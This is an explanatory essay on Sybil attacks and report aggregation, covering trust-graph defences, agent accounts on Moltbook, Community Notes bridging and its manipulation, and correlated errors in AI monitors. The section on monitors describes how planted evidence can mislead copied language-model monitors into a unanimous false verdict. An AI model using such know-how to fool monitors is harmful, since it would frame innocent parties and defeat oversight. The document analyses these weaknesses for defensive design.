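The argument rules out a guarantee against Sybil attacks, but some attacks may still fail. Limiting each attacker to a few identities may be enough for some purposes. For example, if an aggregation rule works when 30% of identities are bad, and each attacker can hold at most ten, it works when 3% of participants are attackers.

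Some systems that seem to work without a central authority still depend on one. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on the organisation that hands out those addresses. A website that asks for a phone number depends on phone companies in the same way, and its protection against fake accounts weakens if numbers become cheaper.

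A company like TikTok runs its platform centrally, but it may not know which accounts belong to the same person, so it isn't the kind of authority Douceur had in mind. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that he gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

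### Making new accounts expensive

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated sign-ups, do little to stop fake accounts. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of Sybil defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, puts the cost of beating one at a fraction of a cent, so beating them for the 15 accounts needed to hide a post costs less than 15 cents. Blocking suspicious internet addresses costs attackers more, but it also shuts out everyone else who shares them.

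A platform can instead make newcomers earn their standing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled this as a game in which players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. In each round a share α of the players leave, and newcomers replace them.

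With permanent names, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. With free names, a cheat just comes back as a newcomer. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which in the model means that established players sometimes cheat them and they put up with it. A player who has paid then has a reason to keep the name. When mistakes are rare and the population is large, average earnings per round are about

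1 − α / (2 − α),

compared with 1 if everybody always cooperated. If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the dues cost the community about 5% of what it could have earned.

To deter cheating, a community has to make an established name worth more than a new one. An honest newcomer looks exactly like a cheat returning under a new name, so the community has to treat both badly. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes.

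A reporting system can similarly limit how many reports a new account can file, or give that account's reports less weight. This delays or weakens some true reports, such as one from a person who joined a site only because a stranger had posted their photograph there.

Dues are also better at stopping people from discarding a bad name than from collecting spare ones. Players in the model use one name at a time, but an attacker can register a hundred accounts at once and let them age together. If the only requirement is to wait a month, a hundred accounts take no longer than one, so the dues have to be something the attacker supplies separately for each account.

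Money has this property, but people differ in how much of it they have. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, α is 0.1 and rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. An honest player can expect to earn about 10 over a whole stay, and cheating once brings an extra 1. A fee that deters the rich from cheating and starting again must therefore be worth at least 100 to the poor, who wouldn't pay that to earn 10.

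Charging a fee for each reporting account has the same problem. A fee of $1 per account, or $20 for 20 accounts, might have deterred some of the teenagers who sold hijacked Instagram accounts for $20 to $50, but they could have reused the 20 reporting accounts against the next victim. The fee would not deter an online shop that stands to gain thousands of dollars when a rival's pages disappear from Google before Christmas.

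### Scores that start from someone trusted

A platform can also let anyone open an account and then decide whom to believe based on who trusts whom. A reputation function uses this network of trust to give each account a score. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that, as Traupman puts it, relabelling the accounts leaves their reputations unchanged. PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages, is symmetric. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric function can resist Sybil attacks.

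To see why, suppose a network has 1,000 accounts and the attacker's is near the bottom of the ranking. The attacker creates 1,000 fakes and has them rate one another exactly as the real accounts do. The function uses only the pattern of links, which is the same in the real and fake halves, so the attacker's copy of the most trusted account gets the same score as the original, and no account outranks it. Loiseau's lecture course *Network Economics* (2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function can protect its ranking even if the attacker can add only one account.

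Asymmetric functions avoid the problem by measuring trust from a particular starting account. The attacker can copy the whole network but can't make the starting account trust the copy. In the maximum-flow method, each trust rating is like a pipe with a limited capacity, and an account's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the starting account. All the trust that reaches the attacker's accounts must pass through links from honest users, so adding more fakes behind those links cannot raise the score of any account the attacker controls.

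Loiseau notes that maximum flow protects scores but not rankings. If some of a rival's trust flows through the attacker, the attacker can cut off that flow and overtake the rival without gaining any trust. PathRank, which ranks accounts by their shortest path from the start, protects both scores and rankings. Anyone ranked above the attacker is closer to the start, so their shortest path doesn't run through the attacker's accounts.

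These methods give up neutrality because somebody has to choose the starting account, which brings back a weak form of the authority that Douceur removed. An honest person still gets a low score if nobody near the starting account knows them. Other designs may do better, since Cheng and Friedman's theorem covers only symmetric functions. For example, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system with a proven guarantee of correctness even under very pessimistic assumptions.

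### Counting links to honest people

Limiting each account's score doesn't limit how many accounts can vote. If a hundred fake accounts connect to honest users through a single link with a capacity of 1, and the platform calculates each account's flow separately, each can score 1. SumUp, a system for counting online votes, calculates the flow from all voters together, so the hundred fakes share the link and get about one vote in total. The attacker's total is then roughly the number of links between fake accounts and honest users, called attack edges.

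Haifeng Yu and colleagues used the same idea in SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit. *Distributed Computing Column 43*, which introduces a survey by Yu, explains that an attacker can easily create identities but will struggle to get honest people to link to them. SybilLimit uses random walks to look for the resulting bottleneck between honest and fake accounts. In a random walk, a program starts at one account, moves to a random friend, then to a random friend of that friend, and so on.

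Alvisi and colleagues explain a simplified version. Suppose the honest part of the network has m links. An honest user who wants to check another account picks √m links at random by taking walks, and the other account does the same. The user accepts the account if the two sets share a link. Each of the second set's picks has a chance of √m/m, or 1/√m, of being in the first set, so the chance that at least one matches is

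1 − (1 − 1/√m)^√m ≈ 63%.

If each side picks twice as many links, the chance of a match is about 98%, so honest users nearly always accept one another. Few links lead out of the group of fake accounts, so a fake account's walks mostly stay inside it and rarely match an honest user's.

This works only if a short walk among honest users ends up almost anywhere in the honest network. Alvisi and colleagues report several studies of real social networks that found it doesn't, and their own experiments support this. People form close communities with relatively few links between them. A walk that starts in one village or university tends to stay there, so an honest user from elsewhere can look just like a fake one.

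The other assumption is that honest people rarely accept fake friends. Alvisi and colleagues tested how much this matters using data from Facebook users in New Orleans (63,392 accounts and 816,886 links). They simulated an attacker who copied the whole network and sent as many friend requests as the network had links, then estimated the conductance, which measures how cut off the most isolated part of a network is. A low value means there is a bottleneck that a defence can find.

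| Share of requests that users accept | Attack edges | Estimated conductance |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 8,119 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 81,434 | 0.020 |

The bottleneck between real and fake accounts is obvious if users accept only one request in a hundred. If they accept one in ten, the network looks as well connected as it did before the attack, even though half of its accounts are now fake. To hide the bottleneck this way, the attacker needs only about 1.3 accepted requests per fake account.

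Real attackers may not build a network of fakes at all. Alvisi and colleagues cite evidence from Renren, a Chinese social network, where very simple attacks defeated the most sophisticated defences of the time. The theory doesn't cover, for example, a fake account that befriends only real people, because all of its links are attack edges and every walk from it goes straight into the honest network.

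Alvisi and colleagues recommend adding simple checks to catch crude attacks. They also recommend a smaller goal, which is to give each user a list of the accounts most trustworthy from that user's position rather than to classify everyone. This suits someone choosing partners for file sharing, but it is less useful to a platform that has to decide whether to believe a report from a stranger, who may be the only witness.

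### Eighty-eight agents per owner

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how easily one person can create many identities when the members are software. The security company Wiz found the site's database exposed and looked at who owned the accounts. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit how quickly anyone could register agents and had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI.

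The accounts were distributed very unevenly among owners. According to The Daily Wire, Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, had registered about 500,000 of them himself. Without those accounts, the average falls to about 59 agents per owner. But an attacker could also have created a third of the platform's population, as Nagli did. On a site that hid posts after 15 reports, even an owner with 59 agents would have almost four times as many as needed to hide a post.

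Moltbook later grew further, and its home page listed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), which also notes that linking an agent to a human operator was optional. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that agents must solve a CAPTCHA before they can post. Because honest agents are supposed to solve the CAPTCHA, it can't stop one owner from running a thousand of them.

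Without the ownership records, researchers have to guess from behaviour which agents belong together. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for four signs among 27,270 agents: identical posts under different names, activity at the same times, names that differ only by a number, and agents that reply to themselves. It found at least one sign in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%. A careful attacker would avoid all four, so the true share could be higher.

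It could also be lower, because these signs don't prove common ownership. In the largest case, 136 agents posted an identical command for creating a cryptocurrency token a total of 2,411 times. One owner may have controlled all 136. But many separate speculators copying the same command would have left the same trace, and treating them as one person would wrongly identify a Sybil attack.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used timing instead. Most Moltbook agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggested that a human was prompting them. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 54.8% were clearly irregular and 15.3% clearly regular. This method can help show whether a person is steering an agent, but not how many agents that person has, so a hundred agents run by one person on a fixed schedule would look independent.

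Li also found that four accounts, acting within a second of one another, had produced 32% of all comments. After the platform intervened, their share dropped to 0.5%. Heavy activity from a few accounts is easy to find and limit, but a limit on comments or reports per account gives the operator a reason to spread the same activity over thousands of accounts, which is harder to detect.

Trust graphs would probably not help much on such a site, because its links are weak evidence of trust. *Agents in the Wild* counted 142,899 pairs of agents in which only one had ever responded to the other, and 3,083 in which both had. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts happened because one agent happened to see another's new post. An attacker can get all the links it needs from an agent that will reply to anyone. In a trading market, completed deals might be a better sign of trust, but only if each deal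 costs something, since an attacker's accounts can also trade with one another.

### One identity per person

Friedman and Resnick prefer a remedy they call a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person one pseudonym per community, and people treat anyone without one with suspicion. A banned member can't return with equal standing, yet nobody in the community learns who they are. This kind of proof, which shows that its holder is a distinct real person without revealing which one, is now called a personhood credential.

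The intermediary doesn't need to know who holds which pseudonym either. Friedman and Resnick use an envelope to explain how this works. Alice writes her new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The signature goes through the carbon paper onto the sheet. Alice takes out the sheet and has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. Cryptographers can do the same with a blind signature. Alice has to wait a while before using her pseudonym, because otherwise the intermediary could guess that it belongs to the latest applicant.

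This privacy matters for reports because a frightened witness might never use a system that stored their passport next to their accusation. Ford and Strauss argue that accountability usually breaks down because people can throw identities away, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person to receive one virtual identity each. If all the parties took place at the same time, they would come close to meeting Douceur's conditions, because everyone has the same resource, one body, and nobody can be at two parties at once.

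The difficulties are mostly practical. People who can't travel or don't have documents may not get a credential, so their reports would count for less. Others may sell or rent theirs. An attacker can still hide a post by paying $10 each for 20 credentials, although 20 accounts now cost $200 instead of a few cents.

An AI agent's credential has to identify its owner. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent could register several times in an agent identity system, so a registry that only issues numbers to agents would have the same flaw as Moltbook. If every agent carried a credential from its owner, a platform could count all the reports from one owner's agents as one report, which would give the average Moltbook owner one vote instead of 88.

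Counting this way loses some information. A company's 50 agents in 50 different markets may all be honest and may each have observed something different. A platform could read all 50 reports as evidence while counting them as one towards any automatic threshold. One person can also own several companies, so a credential for businesses would need to identify the people who control each company.

### Five monitors that make the same mistake

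Separate identities don't guarantee separate judgement even when there is no attacker. Suppose the company that runs the market of 1,000 trading agents wants to be more certain before it suspends anyone. It runs five monitors and acts only if at least three flag the same agent. Each monitor wrongly flags 2% of the 980 innocent agents. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that three or more flag a particular innocent agent is

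10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008.

On average, the company then suspends about 0.08 innocent agents per market, or one wrongful suspension in every 13 such markets. If the monitors always make the same mistakes, the company suspends about 20 innocent agents, just as it would with a single monitor. Five copies of one language model with the same instructions and evidence might come close to this, although randomness in text generation would make them differ now and then.

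Suppose a common cause misleads all five monitors into raising some of their false flags, and the rest of their false flags are independent. Even if the shared portion is small, it causes most of the harm that complete overlap would.

| Share of each monitor's false flags that all five make | Innocent agents that at least three flag |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| 10% | about 2 |
| 50% | about 10 |
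| All | about 20 |

With an overlap of only 10%, the company suspends about 25 times as many innocent agents as it would if the monitors' mistakes were independent. Adding monitors wouldn't help, because they would make the shared mistakes too.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

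Using models from different companies helped only a little. Having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and size. A company that picks the five best models may therefore get five that make the same mistakes. The models in the study are much weaker than those of late 2026, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

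These percentages can't be applied directly to the market example, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while a monitor can be wrong about an innocent agent only by flagging it. Two monitors that are both wrong about an innocent agent therefore always agree. The company needs to know how often a second monitor wrongly flags an agent that the first has wrongly flagged. That rate would be 2% for independent monitors and 100% for identical ones. The study suggests that 2% is too optimistic, but it doesn't show where a pair of real monitors would fall between the two.

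Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation is closer to a flagging system. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés for each of 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With the language models, around 20% received none. Some of those applicants were a poor match, and every competent judge should have turned them down. But an applicant whom one model underrated could not count on the other firms to correct the mistake.

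Similar errors also weaken the review that follows a flag. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, the marking model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given them too. The first calculation for the market assumed that a reviewer clears nine in ten false flags, but a reviewer that runs on the same model as the monitor may accept the monitor's mistaken reasons and clear far fewer.

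Monitors can make the same mistakes because they read the same input, as well as because they were trained in similar ways. In Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment, unlabelled reviews caused many of the false alarms across five quite different models. Replacing one of the models would probably have helped much less than labelling the reviews did.

Someone who wants to frame an innocent agent can exploit copied monitors. Planted evidence that misleads one monitor will probably mislead its copies too, so the reviewer sees a unanimous verdict instead of a single doubtful flag. The company should count copies that agree as one monitor.

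A monitor that makes different mistakes from the existing one can be worth having even if it makes more of them. Suppose the company flags an agent only when two monitors agree. Two identical monitors with a 2% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 20 innocent agents. Replacing one with a monitor that has a 4% false positive rate but errs independently would reduce that number to about 0.8. But the new pair would catch about 16 of the 20 violators instead of 18, assuming each monitor catches 90% and they miss different ones.

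The company can measure the overlap before it relies on a vote. It could run all five monitors on 10,000 cases it knows are innocent and count those that three or more flag. Independent monitors would produce about one such case, and identical ones about 200. A result of 20 would suggest that about a tenth of each monitor's false flags are shared by all five. The test cases should include innocent agents with planted evidence against them, because monitors that rarely make the same accidental mistakes may still all flag an agent because of the same forged evidence.

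## Requiring agreement between opposed groups

Identity checks don't help against twenty real people who choose a target together, as the members of E47 did. An aggregation rule can still discount their reports if it considers how often the same people have agreed before. Bridging does this by counting support only to the extent that it comes from participants who usually disagree. Under a bridging rule, twenty reports from people who always vote together may count for less than five from people who rarely agree.

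Simpler rules don't use these patterns. A plain threshold counts reports, so any group with enough members can reach it. A majority rule depends on the share of participants in favour, so a group can win by outnumbering its opponents. Under bridging, the group also has to win over some of those opponents.

The best-known example is Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on X. Users write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough. Meta has adopted the same approach. Meta's *Community Notes* explains that a note appears only if people who disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. A note publicly labels a post as misleading, so people have reasons to push through a false note about an opponent or block a true one about a friend, even though a note doesn't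 suspend anyone.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, at first counted a note as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive, and that raters tended to favour notes from their own political side. Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging model on 28 February 2022. *Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the programme's original name, describes the model.

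### The scoring model

A rater can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the model records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how favourable ratings are in general.
- i_u is the leniency of rater u, which is high for someone who calls most notes helpful.
- i_n is the helpfulness of note n. This is the score that decides whether X shows the note.
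- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

A program searches for the values that best predict the ratings, without any data on the raters' politics. People who judge the same notes in the same way therefore end up with similar viewpoints. Which side gets the positive numbers is arbitrary.

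The program also penalises large values, to avoid drawing strong conclusions from a few ratings. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each value for the mean, leniency and helpfulness, but only 0.03 times the square for viewpoint. If viewpoint and helpfulness could explain a note's support equally well, the lower penalty makes the program favour viewpoint as the explanation. X shows a note only if its helpfulness is at least about 0.40.

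### An example with two camps

Suppose 100 people rate a note, and the overall mean and every rater's leniency are both 0.17, the typical values used in *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Ninety raters belong to a camp with a viewpoint of 0.5 and rate the note helpful. The other ten belong to a camp with a viewpoint of −0.5 and rate it not helpful. The note has 90% approval, which would have been enough under the old majority rule.

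The best fit gives this note a viewpoint of about 0.85, so the last term of the formula is about 0.42 for the larger camp and −0.42 for the smaller one. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that a note's helpfulness is essentially the average of what remains of its ratings after subtracting the other terms. Each "helpful" rating from the larger camp leaves 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 − 0.42 = 0.24. Each "not helpful" rating from the smaller camp leaves 0 − 0.17 − 0.17 + 0.42 = 0.08. The average is about 0.22, which the penalty reduces to 0.19. X does not show the note because the viewpoint term accounts for most of the larger camp's support.

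The table shows how the score changes with the smaller camp's ratings if all 90 people in the larger camp still rate the note helpful.

| Ratings from the smaller camp | Approval | Helpfulness score | Does X show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rate it not helpful | 90% | 0.19 | No |
| Nobody rates it | 100% | 0.28 | No |
| Eight of ten rate it helpful | 98% | 0.43 | Yes |
| All ten rate it helpful | 100% | 0.49 | Yes |

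All four notes would pass either the 84% rule or a plain threshold of 50 helpful ratings. The second note has unanimous support, but only from one side, so the program can attribute much of that support to the raters' viewpoint.

In this example, one person in the smaller camp who switches from "not helpful" to "helpful" raises the score by about 0.030, while the same switch in the larger camp raises it by only 0.005. A large camp therefore has difficulty winning alone, but a few ratings that appear to come from the other side can decide the result.

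The example simplifies the real system by keeping the raters' viewpoints fixed. X estimates them together with everything else and scales the penalties slightly differently.

### What bridging gives up

X leaves most notes undecided. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, through January 2025, 7.9% of notes had helpful status, 4.0% were not helpful, and 88.1% needed more ratings. Bertani and colleagues report that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, while a post gets half of its reposts in about six hours.

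The undecided notes are often about the most contested subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and sorted some of the notes by topic. X had published 27.2% of the notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration. Both political camps want to stop scammers. A reporting system that used bridging would probably also work best for violations that everyone condemns. It would be weaker when one camp wants to protect its own members, because that camp could block a true report by not supporting it.

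Bridging may make people's ratings of each other less partisan. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. They measured how neatly contributors split into two opposing groups, based on their ratings of one another's notes. This measure fell from 0.74 to 0.65, even though contributors became harsher overall, with the share of negative relationships rising from 32% to 39%. X had told contributors about the new rule in a banner, so they may have adapted to it. The pattern also held among people who were active in both periods, but other changes on the platform could also explain it.

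It's less clear that the notes improved. Bertani and colleagues asked ten people to judge each of 160 notes, and those written after the switch did better on average, but the difference could easily have been chance. They picked the notes at random, whether or not X had shown them, so the comparison tests what contributors wrote and doesn't show whether bridging selects better notes than a majority rule would.

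### Voting down a true note

In March 2025, the account Shadow of Ezra claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that a note refuting this gained helpful status within about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note lost its status. CJR found at least twenty other cases in which Shadow of Ezra or another channel made a similar appeal.

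The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show how many subscribers were eligible to rate notes or did what the channel asked. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) studied disappearing notes more generally by rerunning X's algorithm without some raters. Removing a small group of raters with dissimilar viewpoints raised the scores of notes that had disappeared more than it raised the scores of other notes. The group's ratings therefore contributed to the disappearances, but according to the paper, they could have been either honest criticism from the other side or a coordinated campaign.

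To find out how many dishonest raters the system can withstand, researchers need to know which notes deserve to be shown. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) made this knowable in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by simulating the notes and raters. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each of 10,750 raters a true leniency and viewpoint. They then generated about 1.8 million ratings, spread over the notes as unevenly as on X, and ran X's code on the ratings. They counted a note as deserving to appear if its true helpfulness was above 0.40 and its true viewpoint was between −0.5 and 0.5.

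The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In the simplest test, where 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, it held back only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In the larger and more realistic simulations, it held back 30% to 40% in the most favourable setting and more than 80% when raters varied greatly in leniency. This suggests that the shortage of ratings causes much of the problem, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

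Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who judged unhelpful notes honestly but tried to suppress helpful ones. When these raters acted separately and always misrated helpful notes, the system published only unhelpful notes once they made up about 12% of all raters. If they misrated helpful notes only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of raters to cause the same failure.

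Coordinated raters did more selective damage when they targeted only helpful notes with one viewpoint. In the most favourable setting, once they made up about 20% of all raters, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to about 1%, while other notes were almost unaffected. A smaller group was enough when honest raters were polarised or chose notes by viewpoint. Across the settings, coordinated raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to suppress nine in ten of the notes they targeted.

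### Why the filter fails

X tries to remove bad raters by discarding the ratings of anyone whose judgements match the system's verdicts less than two-thirds of the time.

Suppose an honest rater and a bad rater each rate the same ten notes, four of which are helpful. The honest rater matches the verdict on all ten. The bad rater misjudges the four helpful notes and matches on only six, so the filter removes the bad rater. But if there are enough bad raters to reverse the verdicts on those four notes, the bad rater matches on all ten and the honest rater on only six, so the filter removes the honest rater instead.

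In the simulations, the filter caught most bad raters until they made up roughly 12% of all raters, and then it stopped working. When bad raters coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest, even while it was still catching many of the bad ones. Turning the filter off made little difference to how much damage coordinated raters did. A filter that judges raters against the system's own verdicts is least reliable when bad raters have begun to control those verdicts.

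Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements track a note's estimated quality after the model has removed the effect of viewpoint. When they added simulated coordinated attacks to real ratings from before the 2024 US election, the attackers moved the scores of targeted notes much less than under the standard model. But their method also estimates quality from the ratings, so a large enough group of bad raters might still distort it.

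The percentages from Truong and colleagues are hard to apply directly to X. They calibrated their simulations on data from about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 people. Far fewer could matter in a small language community. Andreou and Sirivianos found that Greek notes received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. The simulated bad raters were also unrealistically good at recognising helpful notes, and X has safeguards beyond the basic publication rule.

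### Opponents who are the same person

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which someone tries to get a poor note published. The model infers an account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so one person can carry out a Sybil attack by making several accounts look like opponents who happen to agree. Checking that a note has support from both sides doesn't expose the attack, because the attacker controls accounts on both sides.

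Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the others are at Stanford. They simulated the attack using real notes and ratings from X, without changing any notes on the live platform. For notes less than two weeks old, they calculated how many extra ratings would lift the score above 0.40. That number depends on how extreme the attacker's accounts can appear. The narrower range in the table is one that their simulated accounts reached, and the wider range covers the viewpoints of real users.

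| Notes with a score below | Could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings (narrower range) | Could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings (wider range) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lowest half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all that fall short) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 10.7%" therefore refers to notes in the lower half and assumes the wider range. An attack this small could not lift notes that raters had clearly rejected above the threshold. Notes already close to the threshold were much easier to lift, though some of these may have been good notes that lacked ratings. A few ratings could also push many published notes back below the threshold.

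Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten ratings would cost about $30. Each account needs a phone number, which costs about $3 a month, and each rating takes about five cents' worth of labour. The estimate is probably too low for a first attack, because it leaves out the work of building up the accounts' rating histories. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old, and ten phone plans would cost $180 if the attacker had to keep them for all six months. But an attacker could reuse the accounts on other notes.

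They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. The model in effect fits a straight line to a note's ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis, and the score is the line's height at a neutral viewpoint. A low rating that pulls down one end of the line can tilt it so that it is higher at the neutral viewpoint. This shouldn't happen in a voting system, and a designer who borrowed the model would need to check for it.

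### Asking people who did not volunteer

Attackers benefit from choosing which notes they rate. X now limits this advantage by calculating a second score from only the ratings it solicited from contributors. If the two scores differ by too much, X does not show the note as helpful. People can still rate any note they like, so the safeguard doesn't reduce the number of ratings.

If X asked a random 1% of eligible users about each note, an attacker with ten accounts would have only about a one in ten chance of getting even one of them asked. To expect ten in the sample, the attacker would need 1,000 accounts. Selvam and colleagues estimate that sampling at this rate would raise the cost of manipulating a note about a hundredfold, from roughly $30 to $3,000. A government or a large company could easily afford that, but would also have to keep a thousand accounts from attracting attention.

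The 1% is an illustration, not a measurement of X's system. X solicits ratings through notifications and a feed of notes that need help, and the people who respond may differ from those who don't. The safeguard can also only stop X from showing a note. As Selvam and colleagues describe it, it does nothing to restore a good note that a group has voted down. In the attacks that Truong and colleagues simulated, groups voted down good notes.

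X also looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, which makes it riskier for an attacker to reuse accounts. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and notes that then score too low have to collect more ratings. Finally, it requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but an attacker with accounts on both sides can meet this requirement with little extra effort.

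Selvam and colleagues tested only the core model, without these defences, so their figures don't show how often an attack on X would succeed. They also assumed that nobody else would respond, although a bad note that X displays attracts more raters, who may quickly vote it down. But the calculation could overstate the number of ratings an attacker needs, because it adds them one at a time and doesn't search for the best combination. The paper doesn't measure how many attacks the new safeguard has stopped.

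### Opposed about what?

X's model places everyone on a single line, which mostly reflects left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by hiding some ratings and predicting them. Adding a second line reduced the typical error by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets, based on where different topics fall. The second line seems to capture more than subject matter, because positions learned from other topics helped predict how people rated notes about COVID and Ukraine.

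The second division affects which notes gain support. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split left from right, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the rejected notes may just have been less helpful, since they also scored low in the two-line model. If X added a second line, it would still have to decide whether to require agreement across both.

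More lines of division could also make the test less meaningful. Selvam and colleagues warn that the model might start to reward agreement across differences in writing style or sense of humour. Two people who disagree about jokes may share a political prejudice, so their agreement would be poor evidence that a note is fair.

A bridging test, which requires agreement between opposed groups, protects people from false reports backed by only one side, but not from a prejudice both sides share. If left-wing and right-wing users both dislike a small religious group, a false report against one of its members could win support from both and pass.

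### Opposed groups of AI monitors

How to define "opposed groups" for AI monitors is an open design question. Community Notes relies on disagreements that people already have. Monitors have no political party, and two that often disagree may differ only in how strict they are. X's model would treat that as a difference in leniency rather than viewpoint.

One option is to group monitors by the mistakes they make. Suppose the company that runs the market of trading agents monitors it with three copies of one model and two of another. If any three flags are enough to suspend an agent, the copies of the first model can do it on their own. A bridging rule would also require a flag from the second model. This helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and choosing models from different developers may not ensure that they do.

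The company could instead infer the groups from past verdicts, as X does. Unlike on X, every monitor can judge every case, so ratings would not be scarce. But the monitors' main disagreement might be about something irrelevant, such as whether a long explanation looks suspicious. And a forged document that fooled every monitor would still produce agreement between the groups.

Another option is to require agreement between groups with opposed interests. For example, a company could require support from both buyers and sellers before suspending a trading agent. A seller who wanted to remove a rival would then need to convince some of the rival's customers. But customers who profit from a seller's cheating could block a true report, and one owner could run agents on both sides of the market. The company would need to know who owned the agents before treating agreement between buyers and sellers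 as evidence that an accusation was true.

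## Weighing reports by the reporter's record

Bridging uses information about who usually agrees with whom. When a platform aggregates reports, it can also weight each one by reporter reputation, a score for how often the reporter's past reports proved correct. If one trading agent's last ten accusations all failed and another's all held up, the company that runs the market has good reason to open the second agent's next report first.

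A target's reputation, such as a seller's feedback score on eBay, records how the target has behaved, not how accurately it reports on others. A seller that cheats its customers may report other cheats accurately because it knows the tricks, and a scrupulous seller may pass on every rumour. Verifying a reporter's identity doesn't show whether their reports are accurate either.

A reporter's record also depends on which cases they choose to report. Someone who reports only obvious spam can be right every time, but that record is weak evidence that they can recognise fraud.

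### Three simulated worlds

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested several ways of using a reporter's record. They built three simulated environments in which AI agents compete and can report one another for breaking the rules.

- In the marketing environment, each agent advertises a product in a short post, and 64 simulated users each vote for at most one post. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, forbid deceptive claims and discrimination.
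- In the chatbot environment, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users pick the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishing environment, agents share a lake of 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 per round. The fish breed, but if fewer than 100 remain, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more.

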